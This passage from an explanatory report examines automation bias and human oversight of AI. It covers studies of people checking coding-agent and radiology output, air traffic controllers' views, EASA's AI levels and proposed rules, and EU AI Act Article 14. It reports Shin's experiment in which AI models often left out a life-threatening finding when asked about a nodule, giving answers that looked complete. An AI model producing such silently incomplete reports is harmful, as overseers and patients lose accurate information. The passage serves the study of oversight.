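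Participants seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, and one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive. Another reason for caution is that the rate fell further than a fading effect would predict. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible one in the same round fixed about 39 percent, so the rate should have fallen back to about that level, rather than to 9 percent. The 11 tasks came from only six people, who may have been unlucky or less able.

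Evidence about skilled professionals is more indirect. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong. Those given inaccurate advice did roughly 40 percent worse than those given accurate advice, whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human colleague. The baseline is again good advice rather than no advice. Because the label made no difference, the result suggests that advice can mislead people even if they place no special trust in machines.

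Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer, surveyed controllers from several countries for her doctorate. In allAfrica's *Air Traffic Control Is Becoming More Automated. Is Regulation Keeping Up?* (2026), she reports that they described complacency, over-reliance and fading manual skills. They said they did not trust AI to do their work, but none knew how AI was already used in their own operations. These findings are opinions about monitoring and include no count of missed conflicts. Still, controllers can hardly decide how closely to check an AI system if they don't know it is in use.

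Shin's own experiments tested AI models without human supervisors. Four models, some of them now old, read 64 invented radiology reports that each contained both a lung nodule and a life-threatening finding. The models mentioned the life-threatening finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8 to 53 percent of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. An answer that omitted the life-threatening finding would look thorough to a doctor and give no sign that anything was missing. The doctor could then make an omission error, although Shin did not test this.

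### How AI papers describe the aviation studies

Dissanayake and colleagues say that reliable performance reduces monitoring, and call this an established pattern. This is a fair short summary, but it leaves out that the effect in the 1993 MATB experiment appeared when reliability was constant and people had other tasks. Neither condition applied to the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' own study. For the pattern they cite, among other works, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*, which is an argument about industrial plants and contains no experiment on monitoring.

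They also say that the short-lived effect of a visible failure resembles complacency in the older research. The older results on this point are mixed. MATB participants kept missing failures after seeing some, but in the life-support simulation a single early failure made students check more for the rest of the session.

Shin makes the stronger claim that people who readily trust an accurate system are the worst placed to notice what it leaves out. The aviation research does not establish this, because its evidence linking trust to monitoring is mixed. The MATB participants were also able to find the failures, though less likely to do so, whereas a person supervising AI may be unable to find the error.

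### What EASA proposes

EASA sorts aviation AI into levels by what it leaves people to do. Level 0 covers background analysis with no link to decisions. At Level 1 the AI supports a person's decisions, at Level 2 it makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it works with little or no human intervention in real time. An aid that needs a controller's consent is roughly Level 1, and one that acts unless the controller objects is closer to Level 2.

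In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, which would set general standards for technical assurance, human factors and ethics in Level 1 and Level 2 systems. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the standards to particular areas of aviation. The comment period for the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. The rulemaking covers EASA regulations on aircrew, controller licensing and air traffic services. In June 2026, EASA also released draft guidance that extends to Level 3, including operations where the human user is remote or absent.

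Among the more modest systems on show, Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit tool from Kairós that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain. Kairós says the pilot still makes the decisions and can trace the tool's reasoning. Tracing the reasoning may help a pilot find a flaw in it, but it will not reveal a fact that the tool left out.

In line with the central lesson of the aviation research, EASA's conference paper warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that authorities should ask whether the expected human role is realistic. It also suggests that aviation organisations' AI tools may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. The coding experiment shows how hard that condition is to meet. Participants went beyond the required checks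 in 65 of 71 cases, but most of the defects remained.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and, unusually for a law, mentions automation bias by name. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, an article in the European Journal of Risk Regulation, explains that providers must enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output.

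In an experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students who were taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions from an automated aid but missed just as many events that the aid had not reported. A provider could therefore meet the awareness requirement without reducing these omission errors.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to aviation. Under Article 2, as amended in the text set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few provisions apply to high-risk AI in products that certain sector laws already regulate, and Article 14 is not one of them. Instead, Article 108, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 108*, amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account" in new aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA presents its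 November 2025 proposal as a response to those requirements.

The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also clarified what a safety component is. A system intended solely to assist users or improve efficiency does not perform a safety function, but the definition still includes any component whose failure would endanger people. An aid that resolves conflicts between aircraft would almost certainly qualify, but it is less clear whether a tool that only organises information for pilots would.

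The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, instead of on 2 August 2026. Pilots and controllers cannot tell from these dates when matching aviation rules will begin, because that depends on separate aviation rulemaking.

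Article 14 also will not cover most people who approve a coding agent's work. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses including safety components of critical infrastructure, exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring, but not writing software in general. An agent editing a company's billing program would normally fall outside the rules, though the same agent could be covered if it sorted job applications.
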